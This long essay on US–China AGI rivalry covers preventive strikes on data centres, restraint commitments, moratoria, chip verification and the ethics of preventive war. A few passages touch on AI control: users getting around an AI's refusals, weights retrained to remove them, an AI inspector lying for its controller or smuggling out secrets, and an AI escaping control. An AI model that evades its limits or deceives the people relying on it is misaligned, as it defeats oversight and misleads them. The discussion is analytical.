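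Both effects seem plausible at different times. While AGI looks distant, uncertainty gives governments reason to wait, because new information will arrive before anything irreversible happens. Once a government thinks a rival may be months away from AGI, more information could come too late, so the same uncertainty could make it more aggressive.

Rivals could also end up at war without deciding to attack an AI project. AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so both sides might enter a crisis expecting to win. Taiwan is the obvious place for such a crisis, since it makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and China claims it.

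This risk appeared early in a game described in TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, in which twelve former officials, academics and AI researchers played out a race to AGI set in 2026. Within an hour, the American team had blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had raised the odds of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. The moderator's judgement is not evidence that China would invade. But China could have seen the export ban, which looked like a peaceful way to slow a rival, as an attempt to make China's decline permanent. In May 2026, the actual American and Chinese leaders met in Beijing, discussed AI and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks.

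### The CNAS report and its headlines

In August 2026, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published a report discussing military strikes on Chinese data centres. Its author, Jacob Stokes, had worked on national security in the Obama administration. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, and examines how this would affect competition between the United States and China.

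Much of the report is sceptical. It argues that AGI would not automatically bring dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth, weapons or influence, which might be too expensive or not work at all. It also finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for the Chinese government but matters less to China's AI community than to Silicon Valley, and may never become its main goal. Both points make a preventive attack harder to justify under RAND's first variable.

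The report makes nine recommendations. One is to run an exercise exploring when and how American leaders might step in to keep China from building AGI, though the report does not itself recommend bombing. Another is to prepare to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Others include tracking the inputs to AGI, keeping American technology from helping Chinese AI, and opening diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI.

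According to Huaqiao (华侨网, 2026), a Chinese-language news site in Canada, the report's options for intervention range from diplomacy and espionage to cyberattacks and military strikes on the data centres that train and run Chinese AGI. Stokes went somewhat further than the list of recommendations at an online event on 3 September, saying that the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and other agencies should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify such measures. The report also covers what a state that had fallen behind might do. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes its suggestion that cyberattacks to sabotage AGI "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

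That headline is roughly fair, since preparing for strikes is a way of considering them. Other coverage presented the preparation as a proposal. OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an AI-generated summary in an international database of AI incidents, called the strikes a recommendation. The coverage gave less attention to Stokes's doubts. A forum comment by Hotznplotzn repeats a line attributed to Stokes, that bombing "would cross a major threshold" in relations between the two countries.

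Chinese-language media reacted angrily. Guancha (观察者网, 2026), a nationalist news site, ran a headline calling the idea "extremely reckless" and said that the report used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacking civilian infrastructure. The word "reckless" came from William Hartung, an American arms analyst in Washington. Huaqiao quotes him as warning that a strike could start a war between two nuclear powers, and that it would be extremely reckless to attack data centres over what they might do in future. Kankan News (看看新闻, 2026), a Shanghai outlet, said in a headline that such talk showed the United States was rattled, and carried a response from Peng Jiahao, a researcher at a Shanghai AI institute.

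The commentary on Huaqiao acknowledged that a think tank's report is not a government decision, but said that openly discussing strikes poisons the atmosphere. This complaint is reasonable because, in the game of mutual fear, a Chinese official who reads that American agencies should prepare for an attack has some reason to think one is more likely, and perhaps to hide data centres or prepare a response. American intelligence might then take the hiding as a sign of a secret AGI project.

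An exercise could still make an attack less likely. In 1964, studying the options helped persuade American officials that bombing China's nuclear sites would achieve too little to be worth the risk. Players in Stokes's exercise could reach the same conclusion if the organisers let them decide that no intervention would work. The exercise would be more dangerous if the organisers took intervention for granted and asked only how to do it. The choice of players matters too, because officials whose agencies would carry out an attack are likely to judge its prospects differently from diplomats who would deal with the consequences.

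### Data centres in an ordinary war

On 1 March 2026, six months before the CNAS report appeared, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services facilities in the Middle East, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026). The attack was a response to Operation Epic Fury, an American military operation against Iran, and had little to do with AGI. The strikes damaged the buildings and interrupted their power supply, and water from the fire suppression systems did further harm. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations.

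This was retaliation during a war, so it is little evidence of whether a state at peace would attack to stop a rival's AI. But it shows that a much weaker country can damage data centres with drones. Brookings notes that data centres are hard to conceal, and that an attacker may only need to disable the cooling, transformers or generators to take a large group of computers offline. Reinforced or underground buildings, jamming and air defences help, but they are expensive and may not stop a sustained swarm of cheap drones.

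The RAND paper recommends hardened, dispersed and redundant data centres, partly because an attacker gains less by striking a project with many sites. This advice assumes that building AGI requires enormous computing facilities. Dispersal looks more useful than hardening against drones, since an attacker who destroyed one site would still have to find and destroy the rest. But the location of the extra sites matters. In May 2025, President Trump announced agreements to build frontier AI data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. A government that wanted to slow American AI could attack one of these without striking American territory, and might reasonably expect a milder response than if it had bombed a data centre in Texas.

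## Removing the reason to strike

Spreading data centres over many sites makes an attack less likely to succeed. A country that leads in AI could also try to make an attack seem unnecessary by convincing its rivals that they would be safe even if they lost the race. The main obstacle is the commitment problem, since the winner could later break its promises.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for promises that rivals could still believe. In the strategy they describe, the United States would promise not to threaten any country's survival, even if AI made that easy. They say this would serve American interests, since a war with a country of similar strength would be extremely damaging even if the United States won.

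### Promises with a price

A government that plans to dominate its rivals can promise restraint as easily as one that doesn't, so a promise alone proves little. Patell and Guest consider four ways to back such a promise with an actual or potential loss to the government making it.

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Possible example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks the promise | A public pledge that stakes its reputation | A dominant state may not need a good reputation |
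| Sunk cost | At once, whatever it does later | Research on making AI respect other countries' sovereignty | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | Keeping that research going for years | An aggressive state would pay too |
| Reducible cost | At once, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third party holds | The assets must be worth more than domination |

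Sunk costs often work as signals in ordinary crises. A state that mobilises its troops shows that it cares about a dispute, because an indifferent state wouldn't go to the expense. But sunk costs don't show restraint. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value in a preventive war. A peaceful American government would accept sunk costs of up to 20 to avoid the war, but an aggressive one would accept even more, because peace would also give it the chance to dominate everyone later. A rival that sees the government accept those costs learns nothing about which kind it faces. The same is true of installment costs.

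The other two kinds of cost can work because the state loses only if it breaks its promise. In Patell and Guest's model, an aggressive government keeps the promise if the penalty is at least as large as its gain from domination. Damage to its reputation is unlikely to be enough. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if they seemed to benefit from it, and other governments could do little to a country that no longer needed them.

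Reducible costs could in principle be much larger. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked a rival, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. But an attacker might capture the chips in the same operation, and a loss that looks enormous today might be trivial to a country whose economy AGI had transformed.

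Congress could make an attack harder to order by requiring the president to consult it first, although the wording would matter. A 2014 bill covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted, or were expected to last, more than a week. A strike carried out by machines in one afternoon would have met neither condition. Under current law, a president can also limit advance notice of some covert operations to eight congressional leaders. Closing such gaps wouldn't stop a determined president, but it would give more people a chance to object.

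### One promise, two outcomes

Patell and Guest show that a rival refrains from attacking only if its chance of being dominated is no greater than the harm from war divided by the harm from domination. If American domination would do the rival 100 units of harm and a preventive war would do it 20, the rival tolerates up to a 20% chance of domination.

The rival sees a 40% chance that the American government values domination at 200, a 40% chance that it values domination at 20, and a 20% chance that it doesn't want to dominate anyone. The United States promises restraint and would lose 30 by breaking its promise. That loss would deter a government that valued domination at 20, but not one that valued it at 200. The promise lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the United States would abuse a decisive advantage from 80% to 40%.

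If the rival is certain that the United States is about to gain such an advantage, the promise doesn't prevent an attack, because a 40% chance of domination is still twice what the rival tolerates. Suppose instead that the rival sees a 50% chance that AI can bring a decisive advantage and, if it can, a 60% chance that the United States would get one first. The chance of domination without the promise is then 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8, or 24%, so the rival attacks. The promise lowers that chance to 12%, which is enough to make the rival wait.

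Patell and Guest think real rivals would have doubts of this kind, which makes restraint more practical than it first appears. The promise also doesn't have to last forever, because a rival that expects to catch up in ten years needs to believe it only for that long.

A large shift in power weakens the promise by increasing what the United States could gain from breaking it. If the more aggressive government valued domination at 2,000 instead of 200, a stake big enough to deter it would also have to be ten times larger. The leaders could also change. Even if the rival trusted everyone now in office, it would attack if it saw more than a 20% chance that an aggressive government would be in charge when the advantage arrived. It might also fear that power would change the present leaders, since no government has ever had so much of it. Regular diplomacy can provide fresh evidence only of what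 a government has intended so far.

Reassurance is also harder when the rival would lose less by attacking. If it would lose only 5 from sabotage, it would tolerate at most a 5% chance of being dominated, so the promise that left a 12% chance would no longer prevent an attack.

### Limits built into the machines

A stronger promise would make domination impossible rather than just harder. Patell and Guest call this a foreclosure guarantee. Developers might leave dangerous abilities out of an AI, or train it to refuse orders to use them. They could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into its model specification, the document that sets out how it should behave. A similar proposal is treaty-following AI, which would refuse orders that broke agreements such as the UN Charter. Special chips might enforce some limits, but could take several years to develop.

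The good behaviour of such an AI doesn't guarantee that it won't attack if its controller can still order it to. An AI that would refuse the order is no longer fully obedient, and rivals have to be sure that it will keep putting its principle above its orders.

That would be hard to prove. Users often find ways around an AI's refusals, and anyone who has the model's weights can cheaply train the refusals away. Rivals would need to know that nobody had altered the model and no unrestricted one existed elsewhere. Even an AI that refused to design weapons might invent something that people could turn into a weapon.

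The AI might also help to build a successor without the limits. Developers could try to make each generation of AI pass the limits on to the next, but this would be technically very hard, and the same method could lock in bad principles.

Weapons could have limits too. Eric Drexler, an early writer on nanotechnology, proposed "active shields" in the 1980s. A modern version might fire only if it detected an enemy attack. Its owner could try to unlock it by faking an attack, and an enemy could try to keep it locked by hiding a real one. A weapon that switches itself off over a rival's territory has a simpler task, because it only has to detect its own location. But a nuclear missile with this limit couldn't be used to retaliate either, so the idea suits interceptors better.

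Patell and Guest also consider a system that would cut power to American military data centres if the United States struck first. A rough precedent is the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return automatically after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A false alarm in the American system could leave the country exposed, so an enemy would have a strong reason to cause one. Patell and Guest think it very unlikely that the United States would accept anything like this today.

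### Preparing to live with a rival's AI

Mazarr's proposal, called Resilient Equilibrium, relies less on any single promise. The United States and China would formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would also watch its rivals' progress closely, invest enough to avoid falling far behind, and prepare its society to withstand AI-enabled attacks. It would keep the means to retaliate, so that nobody could expect a first strike to go unpunished.

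The plan assumes that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. No single advance would then let one country dominate the rest, so a broken pledge would be much less dangerous. Mazarr concedes that the calm could end if leaders came to believe there was one profound threshold.

Neither country can verify in advance that the other will keep a pledge not to attack, but each can try to verify how far the other's AI has progressed. Dispersed data centres and surviving forces would limit what either side gained by attacking anyway. But if one side secretly pulled far ahead, the other might find it had prepared for a much weaker opponent. The plan also asks the United States to keep up with China, and Chinese officials may see little difference between that and trying to win.

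Under the strategy that Frelinger and Mueller call AGI Rideout, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and learn to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, rather than try to win the race or slow it. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes. This requires the least verification of any approach here, because the United States could do it alone, with no agreement for anyone to break. It still needs good intelligence about what to defend against, and it fails if a rival's weapons improve faster than the defences. Some countermeasures could also alarm the rival. China might see a system that stops its missiles as preparation for a first strike, whatever its builders intended.

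In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Mueller adds that states can reward restraint, for example by sharing technology. In Powell's model, this kind of early concession can prevent war. The rising state could punish cheating relatively easily by ending the sharing, but it couldn't take back what its rival had already learned.

### A moratorium

Countries could also agree not to build superintelligence for now. Critics often reply that each country would do better by racing, whatever the others did. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) tests this claim with a game in which two states each choose once whether to race or pause. A state that pauses puts safety first and can still win, but is less likely to. A winner that raced has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, which harms both states equally.

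A safe victory is worth 1, and C is the cost of losing control on the same scale. W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, so a safe loser gets 1 − W. Uncertainty about the technology is σ, and s is the chance that a racing winner keeps control, here 0.85. Let q be the rival's chance of winning if both states make the same choice, which depends on the gap in their capabilities, and let B be (1 − s)/σ. A state is willing to pause alongside its rival if C is at least

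W(1 − e^(−B))q/(1 − s) − 1.

It pauses even if the rival races when C is at least

sW(e^B − 1)q/(1 − s) − 1.

The table applies these formulas to a race in which the winner takes everything (W = 1) and σ is 0.1.

| Outcome | States evenly matched | Leader has an 88% chance in an equal race |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Leader pauses and follower races | Never | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
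| Each pauses only if it expects the other to | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Never |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A moratorium can therefore be in both states' interests if they fear losing control enough. It is easier to sustain if winning matters less. With W at 0.7, evenly matched states would both race only if C were below 0.8. Doubling σ to 0.2 has about the same effect, because neither side can be as confident that racing would benefit it.

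Between the extremes, evenly matched states face a trust dilemma. In the model, the more both sides fear the technology, the less proof each needs that the other is pausing. If C is 2, a state does better by pausing only if it is at least 79% sure that its rival is pausing too, but that threshold falls to 20% if C is 5.

A state that secretly races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50% to 82%. With C at 2, the paused state's expected payoff is −0.06, compared with about 0.13 if it also raced. That state would therefore resume its own project as soon as it discovered the cheating. A state that expects to be caught quickly has little to gain from cheating, because its head start would be short.

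Roussel and colleagues argue that governments have begun to take the danger more seriously since 2023, citing expert warnings, polls and new AI safety institutes. But they note that the model has only two players and ends when one succeeds. They expect that a moratorium would be harder with more players.

If alignment succeeded, the 15% chance of losing control would fall to near zero, which would weaken both this case for a pause and Katzke and Futerman's. A moratorium may therefore be easiest to agree on while everyone still doubts they can control what they are building.

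### A shared programme

Rivals could instead build advanced AI together, under international supervision. A government has little reason to bomb a project it partly owns, and the members could share the benefits as well as the risks. They would have to verify that no member was running a separate project or taking the shared model for its own use. Cheating could be worse than under a moratorium, because the cheating member would start with everything the joint programme had learned.

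The members would also have to decide whose orders the AI should follow. If every member had a veto, the programme might do nothing when it was most needed. If a majority could give the orders, an outvoted country might feel as threatened as it would by a rival's AI. The country hosting the computers could send soldiers to seize them, so the members might spread essential parts of the system across several countries.

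The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in 1946. Under the Baruch Plan, an international authority would have controlled dangerous nuclear activities, and no country could have vetoed punishment for violations. The United States would have given up its bombs only after the controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted disarmament to come first. The plan failed because neither side wanted to trust the other in the meantime. A country with a lead in AI would probably also demand that controls come first.

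### Counting chips

Any agreement to limit AI needs something that inspectors can count. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Brundage argues that computing hardware is the best candidate. Training the most capable models takes huge data centres that are hard to hide, and only a few companies can make the chips or the machines that produce them. Inspectors could try to account for how each large group of chips was used. Since a chip can do only so many calculations per second, they could estimate how much computing power remained unexplained, which Brundage calls "dark compute".

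A small share of unaccounted-for chips could still be dangerous. Suppose a country has 10 million advanced chips and inspectors account for 95% of them. The remaining 500,000 would be enough for five secret projects of 100,000 chips each. To rule out any such project, inspectors would have to account for more than 99%.

Knowing where the chips are is also not enough, because one country may use a data centre in another, and better algorithms can get more out of the same hardware. Brundage doubts that outside observation alone could distinguish military from civilian work, or permitted from forbidden work. Special hardware might confirm that a model had not changed or had stayed within agreed limits, without revealing everything else about it. Inspectors would combine this with checks of the software, much as nuclear inspectors combine visits with satellite pictures.

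In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its military and civilian uses are so intertwined that inspectors would have to pry into both military and economic secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel that makes military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. This would address one of Jervis's two conditions by making defensive and civilian systems easier to tell apart from offensive ones. But a cheat could leave the watermark off, so inspectors would still have to look for unmarked systems.

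Brundage recommends escalating penalties for violations, with clear triggers for each penalty. Other countries could stop selling chips to the offender, switch off some of its chips remotely, or impose tariffs and embargoes. In extreme cases they could threaten military action. Brundage distinguishes this from a preemptive strike because the offender would have broken a known rule. That makes the threat more predictable than the ones in MAIM, but it could still lead to war between nuclear powers. Past arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, and governments may not have that long if Brundage's forecast for AI is right.

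### Whether obedient AI could help

Brundage urges governments to find ways of using AI to verify agreements. One possibility is an AI inspector that runs on a sealed computer inside a laboratory after both sides have examined it. It could read the laboratory's records, report only whether the laboratory had complied, and then erase itself, whereas a human inspector would remember any trade secrets they saw. If the method worked, governments might accept much more thorough inspections than they allow today.

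But an obedient inspector has to obey somebody. It would lie for the laboratory if it followed the laboratory's orders, and it might smuggle out secrets if it followed the rival's. Both sides would have to be sure that neither could give it new orders after it started, and that the laboratory hadn't shown it false records. Asking the laboratory's own AI whether it had helped to prepare an attack would prove very little, because its answer would be only as honest as its controller wanted.

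AI could also make agreements more binding if each country's military systems refused orders to violate them. Each government would be tempted to keep an unrestricted copy. But even a removable limit could be useful if removing it took time. If a country needed six months to replace the software in most of its drones, and its rival could see the work begin, the rival would have some warning before an attack. An obedient AI could help a government speed up the replacement or hide it, so both sides would have to keep testing how much warning they would get.

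### Talks between the United States and China

The American and Chinese governments have made some progress on AI since their leaders' meeting in May 2026, but have announced nothing like a system of inspections. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), officials held a first AI dialogue in September as part of trade talks. During President Xi's visit to Washington later that month, the two governments formally established the dialogue and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments as planning another exchange by the end of November. The White House's name for the dialogue is the Super Intelligence Dialogue, but "super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

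Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Euronews reported their public disagreement in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither side had explained how this would work. The agreement Bessent described goes further than a 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the control of nuclear weapons.

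The understanding could help prevent what Brundage calls a flash war, in which automated systems react to one another faster than people can intervene. An incident channel could help too, if officials were ready to use it quickly. But neither would stop a leader who deliberately ordered a first strike, since a human would be involved from the start.

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese users rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said China was ordering few of the American chips it could still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. He thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, other countries will be less able to punish it by withholding chips. Brundage also warns that two separate supply chains could make the world's computing power harder to track.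 Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

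## The moral judgements a first strike requires

If reassurance and inspections fail, a controller who fears a rival's AI still has to choose between attacking and waiting. An obedient AI could estimate how likely each choice is to end in war or defeat. But to recommend one, it would also need moral judgements about how bad those outcomes are and whom it is permissible to kill, and it would have to get those judgements from its controller.

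A controller who defers to international law still has to make a moral judgement. The UN Charter lets states use force in self-defence if an armed attack occurs. The philosopher Jeff McMahan, in *Preventive War and the Killing of the Innocent*, notes that lawyers dispute whether this allows a preemptive strike against an imminent attack, but agree that preventive war is illegal. Obeying the law would mean accepting the risk of defeat, and the controller would have to decide whether the reasons for the rule still hold when the danger is a rival's AI.

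### When a state may strike first

Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars*, the usual starting point, rejects any attack that is merely preventive. Soldiers who might threaten a country one day are doing nothing wrong, so killing them now is much harder to defend than killing soldiers massed for an invasion, who are part of an aggressive plan. But Walzer allows a state to strike before the enemy is about to fire if it faces a "sufficient threat", which has three parts: an evident intention to injure, active preparation that makes the intention dangerous, and a situation in which waiting greatly increases the risk.

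Walzer's example is the Six Day War. In May 1967, Egypt massed troops in the Sinai, expelled UN peacekeepers and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships. President Nasser announced that if war came, Egypt's goal would be to destroy Israel. Walzer thinks Egypt probably did not intend to attack first. But it could keep its regular army on the border indefinitely, while Israel relied on reservists who could not stay in uniform for long. Walzer therefore considers the Israeli strike legitimate, although an Egyptian attack was probably not imminent.

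A rival's AGI project could easily meet the condition about waiting, since a later defence might be impossible. Intention and preparation are harder to establish. Walzer does not count leaders' boasts as threats. Nor does he count the military preparations of an ordinary arms race, unless they break a limit the two sides have formally or tacitly agreed. By this standard, slogans and new data centres would not justify an attack, but secretly training a forbidden model after signing a treaty might. Hendrycks and Khoja draw the line much earlier. They argue that pursuing dominance through superintelligence can count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Their argument is stronger if the rival plans to subjugate other countries than if it merely wants to be far ahead of them.

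David Luban, in *Preventive War* (2004), asks what would happen if most states accepted a general right to attack whenever fighting now was better than fighting later. India and Pakistan could each claim a right to attack the other, as Henry Kissinger warned. The Cold War superpowers could have done the same whenever one of them saw a good opportunity. States would base these decisions on guesses about distant threats, and after a war nobody could find out whether the guess had been right. Rivals would also become legitimate targets for each other, because each would know that the other might attack. Luban adds that dishonest governments could exaggerate threats, but thinks the other objections are stronger because they apply even when everyone is honest.

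Shue (2005), in *Preemption, Prevention and Predation*, considers mutual fear a more serious danger than Luban does. If states generally accept that they must not strike first, each has less to fear from the others and less reason to attack them. A right of preventive war has the opposite effect, so a government that claims a right to destroy dangerous AI projects may make its rivals more dangerous. Shue's argument does not cover opponents who would attack whatever anyone else did, and some controllers might be such opponents. But a policy aimed at them would also frighten every controller who expected to be mistaken for one of them.

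Luban makes an exception for rogue states such as Hitler's Germany. A rogue state is militaristic, has an ideology that approves of violence and a record of acting on it, and is building up its power to threaten others. Against such a state, Luban measures imminence by probability instead of time. An attack that is, say, 80% likely counts as imminent even if it is years away.

Governments are not permitted to reach that threshold by adding up small yearly risks. A 10% chance of attack each year adds up to about 80% over 15 years, but a rival that poses such a risk probably has no plan to attack. In Schelling's model, small risks like these eventually make striking first rational, but Luban denies that they make it right.

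Luban also allows only the likely victim to fight a preventive war, and only to stop an armed attack that would violate its people's basic rights. Protecting prosperity is not enough. If it were, Japan could have justified attacking Pearl Harbor to secure its supply of raw materials. A country that expected to become poor and unimportant after losing an AI race would therefore have no right to strike. A country that expected to be conquered might have that right, but only if its rival fitted the description of a rogue state. American and Chinese officials would probably disagree about which of their countries fitted that description better.

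Luban's limits don't allow a state to attack over harm another state doesn't intend, such as pollution. This would rule out attacking a careless project whose AI might escape control, however many people it endangered. The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would instead allow narrowly targeted airstrikes against reckless projects as a last resort, and require the attacks to stop once the threat was gone. Obedient AI would make this disagreement less important, since the main danger would then come from what people intended.

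### Harming people who have done nothing yet

McMahan is most concerned with the people a preventive attack would kill. He imagines a five-year-old whose genes give him a greater than 99% chance of becoming a serial killer, whatever treatment he receives. Locking the child up for life might be permissible, but it would wrong him, and society would owe him compensation. Most soldiers who die in a preventive war are in the child's position, because they may not know about their government's plans and might have left the army before it carried them out. Technicians and guards killed in a strike on a data centre would have an even stronger complaint than these soldiers.

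McMahan thinks people can lose this protection before they attack anyone, by planning an attack, firmly intending one, or committing an earlier offence that makes one more likely. If Iraq had still had weapons of mass destruction in 2003, it would have been breaking the 1991 ceasefire, which could have made it liable to a preventive attack. Breaking an AI treaty could have the same effect.

McMahan thinks a very strong case can be made for Israel's 1981 raid on the Osiraq reactor, partly because he believes it killed nobody. Israel bombed the site on a Sunday, when he says the French engineers were away. But the raid is generally reported to have killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. A controller who plans a bloodless strike should likewise be prepared for deaths.

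AI could weaken McMahan's objection in one respect. If machines would do the other side's fighting, an attacker might be able to destroy them in advance without killing anyone. The attacker would still need good evidence that an attack was coming, which McMahan thinks is almost never available because so many people with conflicting aims influence what a state does. An obedient AI might leave the decision to one person, so there would be fewer minds to predict, but also fewer people to notice if that person changed their mind. Evidence about the machines is poor too. Rendall and colleagues describe current assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently wrong.

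### Sabotage and missiles

Hackers could stop a rival's project by secretly corrupting a training run, without hurting anyone. Missiles could also stop it by destroying three data centres, but they would kill several hundred people and might start a nuclear war.

Imminence depends on what the rival is about to do, so on a strict reading either both attacks meet the requirement or neither does. Walzer gives some support for treating sabotage more leniently, because he warns against reading every hostile act short of war as a sign that war is coming. Such an act can be an offer to limit the quarrel. But the victim would have to see it that way, and might not if the sabotage looked like preparation for something worse.

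The requirement of necessity is a strong objection to a missile strike. Walzer prefers measures short of war whenever they seem likely to work nearly as well, so a state that could stop the project by hacking should not bomb it. By the same reasoning, it should not hack the project if talks or inspections would be enough. A controller who thinks the rival is days from success will find this test much easier to pass than one who thinks the rival is years away.

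An attack is proportionate if the harm it does is not excessive compared with the harm it prevents. Sabotage that stays bloodless and secret can meet this test fairly easily. The missile strike meets it only if the danger from the rival's AI outweighs the deaths and the risk of nuclear war. Banta (2018) argues in *Grasping neither war nor peace* that defenders of preventive war neglect the aftermath, such as the resentment of a population that did nothing to provoke the attack. Banta also cites the legal scholar Harold Koh's warning that people who think someone is about to kill them have no incentive to use measured force. A controller who expected nuclear retaliation would be tempted to hit the rival's missiles as well as its data centres.

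*The Preventive Use of Force* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2004) proposes a compromise on who can authorise preventive force. A state that wanted to use it would first have to present its evidence to the UN Security Council and agree to an impartial investigation after the attack. If the investigation found the attack unjustified or excessive, the attacker would face penalties. If it found the attack justified, the states that had opposed it could face penalties instead. If the Council blocked the proposal, the state could take its case to a coalition of democracies, which would follow similar procedures.

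This would work badly against a great power's AI project. China and the United States can each veto Council decisions, and Buchanan and Keohane quote a scholar who compared the veto to an electrical fuse that protects everyone when the great powers are in sharp conflict. China would be unlikely to accept a coalition of democracies as an impartial judge. Presenting the evidence beforehand would also give the target time to copy its model to another site. An attacker that gained a decisive strategic advantage from the strike could ignore the investigators. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that states could deposit assets in advance to cover compensation, but, like AI chips held abroad, these would have to be worth more to the attacker than domination.

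Secret sabotage does worst on this test, because outsiders can't authorise or review an attack they don't know about. Missiles are far more dangerous, but everyone can see who fired them and demand an explanation. The attacks rank differently on the four tests, so the controller has to decide how much each test matters.

### One decision under five moral views

Some invented numbers show how far the decision depends on such judgements. Suppose a rival is close to AGI, and all of the controller's advisers agree on these chances:

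| Choice | Nuclear war | Rival rules permanently | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1% | 30% | 69% |
| Sabotage | 2% | 18% | 80% |
| Missile strike | 11% | 6% | 83% |

Sabotage reduces the chance of the rival's permanent rule by 40%, and a missile strike by 80%. Suppose a nuclear war does 100 units of harm to the present generation. The rival's rule is oppressive but leaves people alive and fairly prosperous, so it does 5 units of harm to each generation. If the controller counts only the present generation, the expected harm of waiting is 0.01 × 100 + 0.30 × 5 = 2.5 units. The next table gives the expected harm of each choice under five sets of assumptions.

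| Moral view | Wait | Sabotage | Missile strike | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the present generation counts | 2.5 | 2.9 | 11.3 | Wait |
| Twenty generations count equally | 31 | 20 | 17 | Missile strike |
| The same, but the rival's rule is a twentieth as bad | 2.5 | 2.9 | 11.3 | Wait |
| Twenty generations, but harm from a war the controller causes counts triple | 31 | 22 | 37 | Sabotage |
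| Twenty generations, and a nuclear war might end humanity | 32.9 | 23.8 | 37.9 | Sabotage |

Counting future generations makes waiting the worst choice and the missile strike the best, because permanent rule would harm all twenty generations and the war would mostly harm one. The strike loses this advantage if life under the rival's values would be only slightly worse. McMahan says the constraint against attacking innocent people can be overridden only if holding back would be disastrous from an impartial standpoint. A controller's dislike of the rival's religion or economic system does not show that it would be, but a controller who sincerely believes the rival's values would ruin humanity's future will think the standard has been met.

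On the fourth view, the right not to be attacked has some weight, so a war the controller starts is worse than an equally deadly war it fails to prevent. Someone who thought this right was absolute would rule out the missile strike without any calculation.

Concern for the future can also count against a strike. The last row assumes a 10% chance that a nuclear war would end humanity, and counts the loss of each later generation as 100. The expected harm of a war rises from 100 to 290, and the missile strike becomes the worst choice. Some philosophers deny that people who never exist lose anything. A controller who agreed with them would ignore this extra harm and still choose the strike.

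Waiting is the best choice under only two of the five views, so it is no more neutral than attacking. A controller who waits accepts a 30% chance that the rival will rule permanently, and accepts it on behalf of everyone who would have to live under that rule. The rival's advisers could draw up the same tables with the names reversed. McMahan remarks that most people think any threat their own country poses must be just, so both sides could sincerely conclude that they should strike.

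### Acting without settling the question

A controller who can't decide between these views could average them. If all five are equally likely to be right, the expected harm is about 20 from waiting, 14 from sabotage and 23 from a missile strike, so sabotage looks like a sensible compromise.

Averaging assumes that the views measure harm on a common scale, and someone who thinks killing the innocent is always forbidden would reject that assumption. It also lets an unlikely view with enormous stakes outweigh all the others. Suppose the controller is 98% sure that only the present generation counts, but sees a 2% chance that a thousand generations count equally. The average then favours the missile strike, although the controller is 98% sure that it is the worst option. Following only the most likely view avoids this, but a controller who was 51% sure that a strike was right would then ignore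 a 49% chance that it was a terrible crime.

Another approach is to keep as many options open as possible, so that people can correct their moral mistakes later. This is close to the idea behind the long reflection. In the example, both nuclear war and the rival's permanent rule might close off most options. The missile strike has the best chance of avoiding both, at 83%, though people who favour this approach out of caution probably don't intend it to lead to a strike.

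The strike could also leave the attacker permanently in charge. If that happened in 10 of the 83 cases, the strike would keep options open 73% of the time, compared with 80% for sabotage. But a controller who trusted its own values might not count its permanent control as a loss of options. Survivors might also rebuild after a nuclear war, but the people it killed would have no options left. To apply the rule, the controller has to decide whose options matter and which losses are worst, and it had hoped to postpone those questions.

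Sometimes the facts weigh so heavily against an option that the moral disagreement matters less. If the missile strike carried a 26% chance of nuclear war instead of 11%, waiting would be better than striking on all five views. The controller could then rule out the missiles without settling the moral questions about future generations or rights. It would still have to choose between waiting and sabotage, and the five views would differ on that choice as much as before.

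## Whether moral reflection can continue among armed rivals

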